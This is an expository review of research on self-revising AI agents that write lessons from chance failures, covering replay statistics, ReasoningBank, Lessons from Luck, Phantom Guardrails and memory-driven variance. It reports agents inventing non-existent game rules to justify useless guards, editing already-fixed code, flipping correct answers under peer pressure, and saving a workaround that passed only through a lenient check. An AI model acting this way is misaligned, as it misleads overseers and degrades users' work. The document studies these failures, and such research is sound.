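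Suppose an invoice has failed and two explanations are now equally likely. Either something about this invoice makes it fail every time, such as an address that the billing tool can't read, or nothing is wrong and the task fails by chance 10 percent of the time. A failed replay is ten times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, so it raises the odds of the first from even to 10 to 1. A second failed replay raises them to 100 to 1. A single success rules out the first explanation.

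More generally, if f is the ordinary failure rate, then after k failed replays

odds of a fault = starting odds × (1/f)ᵏ.

Replays are less informative for an agent that often fails by chance. If it fails by chance half the time, each failed replay only doubles the odds that the cause is a fault rather than chance. Starting from even odds, it takes four failed replays to pass 10 to 1 and seven to pass 100 to 1.

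Starting from even odds may also overstate the chance of a fault. If only one invoice in 100 has such a fault, the odds after the first failure are about 10 to 1 against it. One failed replay makes them roughly even, and it takes three failed replays to reach about 100 to 1 in favor of a fault. Replaying each failure once would add only about 10 percent to the invoice agent's number of runs.

The agent has to replay the task before it changes anything. If it writes a new rule first and then reruns the invoice, a chance failure will go away 90 percent of the time even if the rule is useless, and the rule will seem to have worked. This is regression to the mean, in which cases selected because they failed tend to do better next time. Jiang and colleagues avoided the mistake by comparing their repaired assistant with fresh runs of the unchanged one, instead of with the original failures. In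 those fresh runs, about a quarter of the individual responses changed without any repair.

Replaying only part of a run can also help. *MM-ToolSandBox* grades a saved record again, which shows whether the grader is unstable. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues ran the model again on saved search results, so changes in the search service couldn't affect the result. If only the grader's verdict changes, the agent has no reason to revise how it works.

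### When a replay misleads

The most obvious danger of a replay is its side effects. Like an automatic retry, it can bill a customer twice. Using a test copy of the billing system avoids this, but the copy won't reproduce a fault that exists only in the real system, such as an overloaded server.

The environment may also have changed before the replay. If an outage has ended by then, the replay succeeds and the agent sees no sign that anything was wrong. A replay one second after the failure may hit the same outage. The factor of ten for each failed replay assumes that chance failures are independent, but three timeouts within a minute may be a single event. Spreading the replays over a day makes them more independent but gives the environment more time to change.

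Some faults cause failures only some of the time. Suppose the fault makes the invoice fail half the time instead of every time. A failed replay then multiplies the odds that the fault is there by 5, and a success multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Starting from even odds, one success still leaves a 36 percent chance that the fault is there, and it takes four successes in a row to bring the odds down to about 1 to 10. If the fault only doubles the failure rate, from 10 to 20 percent, that takes 20 successes in a row. An agent running that many replays is measuring a failure rate, and the results of its ordinary work may be an easier source of data.

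Even when a failure has a fixed cause, the agent may not be at fault. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably raise consistency, compared with the full set. This is what one would expect if the faulty tasks mostly gave the same wrong verdict every time. Replaying such a task would make a fault seem overwhelmingly likely, but the fault would be in the test rather than the agent.

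Perfect repeatability would cause a different problem. Thinking Machines Lab has published software that makes a model's arithmetic independent of the batch size. If an agent ran with that software, temperature 0 and saved responses from every tool, a failed run would fail the same way on each replay, even if a slightly different wording of the request would have succeeded. The replay would then have to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased each task five ways and found that models differ widely in how much the rephrasing affects them.

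### Can the model tell by itself?

A model that could recognize a chance failure without running anything again would save compute. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, studied the related question of whether a model can tell which of its revised answers are improvements. A model answered a multiple-choice question, learned that several other models had chosen a different answer, and answered again. The other models gave no arguments. In one case, the model correctly answered that heat moves from a hand to an ice cube, then switched to the opposite answer after three other models chose it.

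Hu calls a revision harmful if the original answer was right and beneficial if it was wrong. To block only harmful revisions, a filter therefore has to distinguish right original answers from wrong ones. Hu scored the answers using the model's stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activity. The scores were judged by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best results for the six model families were between 0.64 and 0.89.

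When a filter relies on a single imperfect score, only the cut-off can be adjusted, and a stricter cut-off blocks more good revisions along with the bad ones. Hu's filter caught about 95 percent of the harmful revisions but also blocked most of the beneficial ones. If the scores for the two kinds of revision follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.72, Hu's average, a filter that blocks 95 percent of the harmful revisions also blocks about 79 percent of the beneficial ones. Even at an AUROC of 0.89, it blocks about 46 percent of the beneficial ones.

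Hu also changed the models' internal activity directly, along the direction that tracked whether an answer was right. This affected how often the models revised, but the rates of harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together over the usable range. A classifier that read the models' written reasons for revising did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46. This is discouraging for lessons, which are also written reasons for a change.

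But Hu studied revisions to answers rather than procedures, mostly in small models. Hu defines any revision of a wrong answer as beneficial. A new procedure, however, can easily be worse than a faulty one or better than a sound one, so knowing whether the old one was sound isn't enough to decide whether to keep the new one. Agents also often have outside evidence that Hu's models lacked, such as an error message. Hu expects such evidence to help, and a replay is one way to get it.

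Research on agents themselves has had mixed results. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their average success rate better than older models' ratings did. The ratings also became better at distinguishing successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Jiang and colleagues let a model overrule their diagnostic system only when the model's confidence was at least 0.8, and agreement with human experts was 67 percent. When they let it overrule the system every time, agreement was 71 percent, a difference of only two cases out of 45.

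Before the invoice agent writes a rule about the billing tool's timeout, it needs an estimate of how often that tool times out. The record of one run doesn't provide this, even if the agent can tell perfectly whether a run succeeded or failed. The agent's training may also have included the fact that timeouts are often temporary, but that doesn't give the rate for this particular tool.

Telling an agent to be more careful may not help much. Wiedmann and colleagues tried increasingly firm instructions to verify answers, the firmest of which told agents not to submit anything until their own checks had convinced them. The share of runs in which the agent checked its answer against reference data rose only from 19 to 22 percent. Giving agents a tool that scored their answers roughly tripled that share. If the same is true of chance failures, a tool for replaying failed tasks should help more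 than an instruction to allow for bad luck.

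## Do language models write lessons from chance failures?

The invoice agent banned its billing tool after a single timeout. In 2026, researchers ran two controlled experiments to test whether real language models make this kind of mistake. Models wrote lessons from purely chance failures in one experiment and proposed fixes when nothing had failed in the other.

People make a similar mistake. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. Someone who takes the usual road to the airport and gets stuck behind an accident may conclude that they chose the wrong road, even though it was the best choice given what they knew. An agent that reviews its own runs has even more opportunity to make this mistake, because it usually writes the lesson after seeing the result.

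### From a failed run to a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system of this kind. After each task, a model judges the run a success or a failure without access to the correct answer. A model then writes a few memory items about the run, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. The system stores these items without further checks. For each new task, it looks up the most similar past tasks and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

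The method helps on average. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 percent and those of two other models by 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. So lessons from single runs can contain useful information, and an agent that wrote no lessons would lose that information.

ReasoningBank gives the model different instructions after successes and failures. After a failure, the model must "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and then write strategies to prevent the failure. The version in the released code also requires "concrete, actionable recovery procedures." Neither version mentions the possibility that the run failed for no reason worth recording. If the invoice agent followed this instruction after a random timeout, it would still have to come up with a reason.

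Some newer instructions are more careful. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) instructs the model to state the evidence for each lesson and how clearly the run supports it, and not to claim that one episode proves a lesson will work in the future.

### Lessons written after bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Kazuki Nakayashiki tested ReasoningBank's released instructions with two small wording changes. The experiment uses 256 invented settings. Each has a routine task, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, and two tools that can do it. The tools cost the same and differ only in reliability. Over their last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 percent.

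In a sample setting, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2 percent) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4 percent). One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only to 83.8 percent. Nakayashiki kept only settings where the better tool would stay at least 10 percentage points ahead even if it failed once more and the worse one succeeded once more.

The experiment then had three steps:

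1. A script produced the record of a previous run. In this record, an agent reads the log, picks the better tool because it is more reliable, and calls it. The experimenter decided whether the call succeeded or failed with a temporary error.
2. A model read the record and wrote a lesson.
3. A fresh session of the same model, called the reader, received the task, the full log, the result of the previous run and one saved memory item. It then named the tool it would call first in the next run.

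Some readers got the lesson from that run as their memory item. Others got a true but irrelevant fact, an unexplained instruction to always use the worse tool, or the lesson that the model had written from the same run with the opposite result. Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers in all, including answers to a mirror-image version in which the previous run used the worse tool. Nakayashiki had published the full protocol beforehand, so nobody could choose the measure to suit the results.

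Share of next runs in which the reader chose the worse tool, averaged over the eleven models:

| Memory item | Better tool had just succeeded | Better tool had just failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the failure | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Order to use the worse tool | 15.0% | 17.6% |

The 11.6 percent could in principle have come from the news of the failure rather than from the lesson. Nakayashiki therefore used a difference-in-differences, which compares how much the previous result matters with a lesson in memory and how much it matters without one:

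effect = (F₁ − S₁) − (F₀ − S₀)

F is how often readers chose the worse tool after a failure, and S is how often they chose it after a success. The subscript 1 marks readers given a lesson written from that result, and 0 marks readers given the irrelevant fact. The estimate is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9.7 to 12.6. The second bracket is only 0.3 points because readers who heard about the failure but had no lesson almost never switched.

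This fits *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), in which three models chose repeatedly between two options that sometimes paid out. When their output had little randomness, they switched options after at most 10 percent of losses. But models without lessons are not always this steady. Other work, such as Horowitz and Plonsky's *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), has found models that react strongly to the most recent result.

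The table also shows that the lesson from the failure had almost no effect on readers who heard that the last run had succeeded. An example from Qwen 3.8 Max suggests why. Its lesson advised the agent to try the other backup tool within the same run if the first one failed. This is sensible for recovering from an error, but the reader applied it to the next run. It chose a tool that had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs over one that had succeeded in 309, because the better tool had "just failed" and the guidance was to use the alternative.

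Nakayashiki uses fixed rules to select and print three lessons that influenced their readers, and all three have this form. How common the form is among the other lessons is unknown. A lesson might also influence readers just by mentioning the failure a second time. Testing this would require giving some readers a memory item that restates the failure without advice.

If the damage usually comes from misapplied recovery advice, it is milder than the damage from the invoice agent's permanent ban, because the advice takes effect only after a failure. In the sample setting, an 11.2-point rise in worse-tool choices would lower the chance of success on the next run by about 2.7 points. The better tool fails in about 16 percent of runs there, so the average loss over all runs would be about 0.4 points. For Qwen 3.8 Max, whose readers switched far more often, the average loss would be about 1.3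 points.

### When is switching reasonable?

A reader can be right to switch after a failure. In half of the settings, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 points. In the other half, the log contained only the totals, and the effect was 18.1 points.

The totals don't show how the failures were distributed over time. The better tool's 38 failures in 240 runs could have been scattered at random, or most of them could have come in a few long outages. If they came in outages, a failure in the previous run is evidence that the tool is down now.

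How common would outages have to be to justify a switch? Suppose the better tool normally succeeds with probability a and the worse one with probability b, and a share x of the better tool's failures come from an outage that will also ruin the next run. After a failure, the better tool's chance of success is then about (1 − x)a, so switching pays if

x > 1 − b/a.

With a = 0.84 and b = 0.60, the threshold is about 29 percent. An agent that has the results in order, not just the totals, could check this directly. If failures are independent, another failure should follow about 16 percent of the better tool's failures. If another failure follows half of them, the tool has outages and switching for one run is the right response.

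A single failure can be conclusive when chance plays no part. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a task in which one of two options is always rewarded and the other never is, until they swap. The first missed reward proves that they have swapped, so switching is the right response. People switched after 96 percent of misses and macaques after 71 percent.

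Sticking with a tool that has changed also has a downside. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), commands that had worked earlier in a task sometimes stopped working, but agents kept calling them, on average 0.93 times per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.67 times for Qwen 3.6 27B.

Real services have lasting outages too. *Assess and Summarize* (2023), a study of more than 6,000 outages at Microsoft, found that those with persistent effects outnumbered those with intermittent effects by about 1.8 to 1. But engineers record an outage only when something serious happens, so this ratio isn't a valid estimate of x for an ordinary timeout.

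So only the 4.2 points are clearly an error. Some of the 18.1 could be reasonable caution, although the readers also saw that both tools were "operational today" and that the log had been stable for months. But caution doesn't explain why the lesson mattered, because readers with the irrelevant fact had the same log and the same news of the failure, and they hardly ever switched. The lesson contained no new observation about either tool. The best defense of the readers is that they were told only that the item came from earlier runs of the task, and might have thought it was based on wider experience.

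### Eleven models and two rewordings

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. One adds a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend something different only if it was not. The other uses the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invites the model to say if nothing needs to change. The table gives the share of choices that went to the worse tool after the better tool failed by chance.

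| Model | Original instruction | Neutral instruction | Decision note | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
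| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

Results varied widely between models, and three never chose the worse tool here. Since each model read its own lessons, the experiment can't show whether these three wrote better lessons or read them more critically. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67 percent of its lessons from failures, more often than any other model, so naming the alternative isn't enough to cause the problem. In the lesson where it attributed a failed shipping request to expected variance, it also advised checking whether the booking had gone through before trying again. That is a useful lesson from a chance failure, and it doesn't involve changing tools.

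Kimi K3 never obeyed the bare order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in 4 of 1,024 answers, but both followed their own misleading lessons more than 10 percent of the time. A developer who tested these models only with planted orders would have missed the problem.

The neutral instruction had the lower average, but it had little effect on Mistral Large 4 and worked less well than the decision note for Grok 4.7. It also changes two things, so the benefit could come from the common wording or from the option to change nothing. Nakayashiki tested both rewordings only where the tools had not changed. An instruction that makes models slower to attribute failures to a tool could also make them slower to detect a real fault.

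### Lucky successes

In the reverse version, the scripted agent picked the worse tool and it happened to work. Unlike lessons from bad luck, lessons from this good luck had no clear effect on readers' later choices. Readers chose the worse tool in 0.4 percent of next runs with the lesson and 0.3 percent with the irrelevant fact. The difference-in-differences was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect, choosing the worse tool 8 times in 256 with the lesson and never without it.

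*Lessons from Luck* offers an explanation that the experiment did not test. The failure instruction presupposes that something was wrong and calls for a remedy, whereas the log of a lucky success contains evidence against the tool that worked. The scripted agent also gives a reason when it chooses the better tool but not when it chooses the worse one.

Lucky successes may matter more when there is no log to check them against. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training runs, the official success came while the robot was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The agent acknowledged in its memory that such an adjustment "can precede success without proving its exact mechanism," but recommended it anyway. The robot then succeeded in 5 of 20 test runs. There was no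 comparison between memories with and without this advice, so we don't know how much the advice contributed to the 15 failures.

### Fixing a failure that never happened

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested a case with no failure. They built a small board game in which a program generates the moves and tags each one as legal or illegal. A model then had to improve the software around a game-playing agent. It read the logs of 12 short games and could switch on any of four guards, or none. A guard is code that checks or changes the agent's inputs and outputs. One guard repairs garbled moves, one adds notes to the board, one blocks moves that leave the board, and one blocks a "special-rule violation."

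The last guard is the trap. It blocks illegal castling, a kind of move that the program never generates, so unless the researchers insert one by hand there is nothing for the guard to do. Five models each made 12 proposals for each of three kinds of log:

- With illegal castling moves inserted, all 60 proposals switched the guard on.
- With only legal moves, each game visiting four different squares, none of the 60 did.
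- With only legal moves, but with a square that happened to repeat in three to five of the twelve games, 15 of 60 did.

In the third case, the models' explanations described violations. GLM-5.1 cited several games by number and wrote that the moves broke "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice." The game has no such rule, and the log tagged all of those moves as legal. The squares had repeated by chance, so the model gave a cause for chance variation in games where nothing had gone wrong.

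Wang and colleagues found that the model wrote false guards only when three conditions held together. First, the pattern had to resemble a rule that the model could know from other board games. Repeated squares planted in four of the twelve games produced 13 false guards in 60 proposals, while a shared column, a diagonal and the corner squares produced none in 180. Second, the model had to be unsure whether it knew all the rules. When the researchers added a note that the tags were complete and there were no hidden rules, the number of false guards fell from 15 to 0. Third, the instruction had to presuppose failures. The original instruction called the games "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. When the researchers called them "logged games" and asked for whatever guards the games warranted, the model again wrote no false guards in 60 proposals.

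These results depend heavily on one model. GLM-5.1 made 11 of the 15 false proposals, while the other four models together made 4 in 48. Three more models, tested later, made 2 in 36. So the evidence for the note and the neutral wording comes mostly from GLM-5.1, whose false proposals fell from 11 in 12 to 0 in 12. That is a large drop, but 0 in 12 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 24 percent. The three conditions are well supported for GLM-5.1 in this game, but much less so for models in general.

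### Instructions that presuppose a fault

Bug reports also presuppose a fault, and experiments with them cover more models and more realistic work. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports after already applying the correct fixes, so the agents should have left the code alone. Five models changed it in 35 to 65 percent of cases. In a smaller test in *Confident and Wrong* (2026), models did so in 60 to 90 percent of runs.

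Checking first did not solve the problem. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug before fixing it, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged rose only from 65.0 to 65.5 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini's share fell from 60.5 to 47.5 percent. Agents often realized that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. Explicitly telling them to make no changes if the bug was absent raised the two figures to 80.5 and 88.5 percent. The invoice agent might therefore replay its failed invoice, see it succeed, and still write a rule, unless it is told that writing nothing is acceptable.

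The option to make no changes also led both models to leave faulty code alone more often. The researchers tested 150 cases in which an earlier patch had not really fixed the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7 percent of these cases with the plain report and in 81.3 percent with the option. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 77.3 and 93.6 percent. The option prevents needless changes but also some necessary ones, as does waiting for a second timeout before acting. Nakayashiki's experiment could not measure this trade-off.

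The same bias appears when models review code. According to *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), asking a model to explain and fix a program makes it more likely to assume that correct code has defects. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) suggests asking models to separate possible risks from confirmed violations. For the invoice agent, "the billing tool may be unreliable" would be a possible risk, and confirming it would take more than one timeout.

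### Repeating the loop

The models in the board game had made one proposal each, but Wang and colleagues also let them add guards over four rounds. In this version, the instruction did not mention failures, and the models saw the current score each round, which was already a perfect 12 games out of 12. The loop accepted any guard that did not lower the score, and it could not remove guards.

A useless guard never makes the score worse, so the loop accepted the castling guard whenever a model proposed it. The number of runs with the guard rose from 1 of 60 after the first round to 8, 10 and 11 after the next three. Removing the words about failing games was not enough to keep the guard out. Some models seem to add something because they are asked for additions every round. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which never proposed the guard in the single-proposal tests, added it in 5 of its 12 runs. GLM-5.1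 also added it in 5 of 12, fewer than before.

Runs added the guard at an average rate of about 5 percent per round. If that rate held, the chance that a run has the guard after k rounds would be 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 64 percent after 20 rounds. But only three of the five models ever added it, and new additions had slowed to one by the last round, so the true figure could be much lower.

One remedy is to accept a guard only if it improves the score. This keeps out every useless guard when the logs contain no failures, but real logs usually contain some. In 2 of 60 runs where a third of the games had real failures, a model proposed the castling guard together with two useful guards. The useful ones raised the score from 8 games to 12, so the loop accepted all three.

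A stricter rule worked better. For each guard, the model had to name one game with a failure that the guard would remove, and a program checked the claim against the game's record. All 60 runs acquired both useful guards, and none acquired the castling guard. In one of the attempts that the program refused, DeepSeek V4 Pro cited a game in support of the castling guard, but the failure in that game was a garbled move, which the guard does not affect.

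The rule works because the program can identify with certainty which games contain a failure and which guard would remove it. The rule would probably not have stopped the invoice agent from banning the billing tool, because the timeout really happened and is on record. If the check reran the failed invoice through the web form, the form would probably succeed and the ban would pass. Requiring a confirmed failure excludes only fixes for imaginary failures, so fixes for chance failures must be tested over many runs to see whether they improve results.

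### How far this applies to agents in use

Each experiment isolates one step of the revision loop. *Lessons from Luck* tests whether a lesson about a real failure that followed a sound decision changes the next decision. *Phantom Guardrails* tests whether a model will propose a fix when nothing has failed, and whether the loop will keep it. Nakayashiki's readers named a tool but never called it, and the castling guard didn't change the result of any game, so neither experiment measured an agent getting worse at its work.

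A real agent's situation differs in ways that could make the problem larger or smaller. It may have no reliable log to check a lesson against, and it may store hundreds of lessons, some of which contradict each other. It will also have carried out the runs it learns from, whereas Nakayashiki wrote them. This made a large difference in another setting. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents experience of a system that had since changed. They succeeded 88 percent of the time after a hand-written history that included a check of the result, but only 46 percent of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, largely because they checked less often.

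Evidence from more realistic work suggests that stored advice seldom does visible harm. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) traced whether coding agents acted on items in their memory and whether doing so helped. It found helpful use in 383 runs and harmful use in 16. In 87 runs, an agent with memory failed at a task that it had solved in all four attempts without memory, but only one of those runs involved harmful use.

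That count doesn't show how much harm lessons from chance failures do, because it covers advice of every kind, and an agent may follow a bad lesson without leaving a clear trace. The final results don't show it either. Runs with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that runs without memory had failed, and failed 15 to 21 that those runs had solved, but two sets of runs without memory also differed from each other by about 18 tasks in each direction.

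## Does self-revision make whole runs less predictable?

A lesson from one unlucky task can change how an agent handles hundreds of later ones. To measure the combined effect, researchers have to run the same agent through the same long list of tasks several times, starting each run with an empty memory, and compare the final scores. If early luck affects later tasks through the memory, these scores should vary more from run to run than those of an agent that keeps no memory between tasks.

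### Three runs of the same tasks

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Salesforce with two methods. Agent Workflow Memory puts all its saved routines into the agent's instructions, while ReasoningBank retrieves only the most relevant lessons for each task. The researchers found that the methods' model judges were noisy, so they used the benchmarks' own verdicts instead.

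The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- WebArena has 812 tasks on websites that include a shop, a map, a discussion forum and GitLab, where programmers share code.
- VisualWebArena has 910 web tasks that also require the agent to understand images.
- SCUBA tests agents on software for managing customer relations. Ye and colleagues used the 267 tasks that still worked.

The benchmarks divide these tasks into twelve groups. GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories, and each set-up ran three times.

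The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, which covered two memory methods in each of twelve groups. In 11 of the 24, it was higher by more than half. On the GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 percentage points without memory, 7.8 with ReasoningBank, and 2.8 with Agent Workflow Memory.

The average scores hardly changed. On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8 to 56.3 percent. The gain had a p-value of 0.23, meaning that a memory with no effect would produce a difference at least this large 23 percent of the time. Adding three more runs of each agent lowered the p-value to 0.07. Agent Workflow Memory scored slightly below the agent without memory on all three benchmarks.

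Earlier studies found larger gains, but with agents that had more room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ReasoningBank reached 53.9 percent on a subset of 684 WebArena tasks. Without memory, the Salesforce agent scored 55.3 percent on a comparable set.

### How much of the extra spread is luck?

Three runs give a poor estimate of spread. Suppose two identical agents each make three runs, and their scores follow a bell curve. The second agent's standard deviation will be more than 50 percent larger than the first's in 31 percent of cases. Ye and colleagues found 11 such rises in 24 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 7. A rise as large as ReasoningBank's on GitLab would happen by chance about one time in four.

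The comparisons also overlap, because both methods are compared with the same three no-memory runs in each group. If those three scores are close together, both methods will appear to increase the spread. After accounting for this overlap, 17 or more of the 24 comparisons would still show a rise about 6 percent of the time if memory had no effect on the spread.

The pattern is weaker when the study's further runs are included. The table shows how often the standard deviation rose in each set of comparisons. The last row is for a third method, in which the agent writes its memory into files, tested on a benchmark of office tasks.

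| Set-up | Comparisons with a larger spread |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, default task order | 17 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini, shuffled task orders | 17 of 36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, both kinds of order | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, both kinds of order | 5 of 12 |
| Two models with memory in files | 10 of 16 |

That makes 56 out of 100, when about half would rise by luck. But a count ignores the size of each rise, and it treats the three no-memory runs as a reliable yardstick. The results on individual tasks provide a better one. If an agent does N tasks independently, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of

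√(W/N),

where W is again the average variance between runs of the same task. With three runs, W is a third of the share of tasks that the agent solved in some runs and failed in others.

On SCUBA's 158 administrator tasks, the agent without memory solved 39.2 percent at least once in three runs and 13.9 percent every time. W is therefore 0.084, so chance alone should give the three scores a standard deviation of about 2 points. The actual figure was 0.3, because the runs happened to solve almost the same number of tasks, though not the same tasks. With Agent Workflow Memory, the standard deviation was 2.1 points. That is a 600 percent increase, the largest in the study, but 2.1 points is also about what chance would produce for the agent without memory.

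The same calculation for all twelve groups suggests that the no-memory runs were unusually steady, with the variance between runs averaging only 55 percent of that expected from chance alone. Across the 60 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, the variance between runs with memory averaged about 1.4 times that expected from chance, so the standard deviation was about 17 percent larger. This assumes that memory doesn't change how much the result of a single task varies. If that is roughly right, the two methods do make runs less predictable, but by much less than the comparison with the actual no-memory runs suggests.

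There is a good reason to expect some increase. Without memory, a longer list of tasks makes the score steadier. With memory, the variance is closer to

W/N + C,

where C is the variance that comes from different runs ending up with different memories. Adding more tasks shrinks the first term but not the second, because a bad lesson affects many tasks in the same direction. C may even grow during a run as the memories diverge.

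### The order of the tasks

In the default order, the easier tasks mostly come first. On two of the three lists that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75 percent of tasks at the start and fewer than 40 percent after task 150. Real customers don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the researchers also tried two random orders. The table shows the average success rates.

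| Method and benchmark | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, WebArena | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank, WebArena | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| ReasoningBank, VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain became an average loss of 4.5 points. Chance gives the score of a whole WebArena run a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so the loss is much harder to attribute to chance than the gain. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in every order. With other models on WebArena, ReasoningBank scored below no memory after the first shuffle, by 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B and only about 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

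The order in which requests arrive is another source of randomness for anyone deploying such an agent. With ReasoningBank on WebArena, changing the order shifted the average score by up to 6.5 points.

A random order may hurt because it adds lessons from early failures to the memory, while an easy start fills it with methods that work. Agent Workflow Memory also lost about 5 points on WebArena, but overreacting to failures can't explain that loss because it learns only from successes. Copying lucky successes might explain it.

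### How an accident becomes a habit

The clearest example of early luck spreading through a memory comes from WebArena's map tasks. When the map website failed to load a route, as it sometimes did, the agent used the haversine formula to calculate the straight-line distance and guessed the driving time from that. In one task, it had to check whether a car could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. It calculated a distance of 21.7 km, multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for roads, and answered yes. The benchmark only checked for the word "yes", so the agent passed and saved the method as a "reliable fallback".

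Ye and colleagues found that this method entered the memory at different times in different runs. The earlier it entered, the more often the agent retrieved and used it later. The page failed at random times, and a lenient check then rewarded the workaround.

This differs from Deming's funnel. Under rule 2, each piece of bad luck affects only one more drop, whereas using a saved lesson can produce more lessons of the same kind. Rule 4, which carries every error forward, is a closer match, but even there an error doesn't make further errors in the same direction more likely. We therefore can't use the funnel's doubled variance to estimate how much a memory should increase the spread.

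Two identical copies of the invoice agent can have different expected numbers of failures only because their first timeouts come at different points. Suppose each copy bans the billing tool after its first timeout and then uses a web form that fails one time in five. Over 200 invoices, a copy will average about 41 failures if its first timeout comes on invoice 2, but 33 if it comes on invoice 40.

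### Chance or bad specification?

Ye and colleagues read some of the memories and suspected a different cause, which they call underspecification. They thought the model that wrote the lessons had too little information about the tasks or the environment. It often recommended using an API, a direct connection between programs, although the agent could only use a browser. It also advised asking the user for confirmation, but there was no user, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

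Other bad lessons came from unclear tasks or faulty checks. One task asked for something to relieve jaw grinding, and the agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the online shop. It gave medical advice instead, failed, and saved a lesson about gathering a patient's details first. In another task, the correct answer was zero dollars. The agent answered "$0.00", but the benchmark required "0", so the agent failed and saved a lesson about searching for purchases under other accounts. These failures would probably recur on every attempt, so they weren't due to chance.

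To test their explanation, Ye and colleagues gave the lesson-writing model the scoring rules for each task, error messages from the website, and a warning against methods that the browser didn't support. Together, these raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points under the first shuffle and 1.1 under the second. They put the recovery at 31 percent of the loss, but it is about 44 percent when measured against the agent without memory. ReasoningBank still scored 2 to 3 points below that agent.

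The size of the recovered part doesn't show how much of the loss came from specification and how much from chance. The extra information may also have kept agents from drawing some lessons from bad luck, since an error message can reveal that a page failed to load. The remaining loss could come from distracting text, poor retrieval or lessons that suit only one task.

Separating the two causes would require an experiment that varies them independently. Half of the agents would write lessons with the original instructions and half with the extra information. Within each half, some agents would write a lesson after a single attempt at each task. The others would attempt each task five times with the same memory and write a lesson only if all five attempts had the same result. The single-attempt agents would have to discard lessons at random until both groups had the same number. All agents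 would work through the same shuffled lists.

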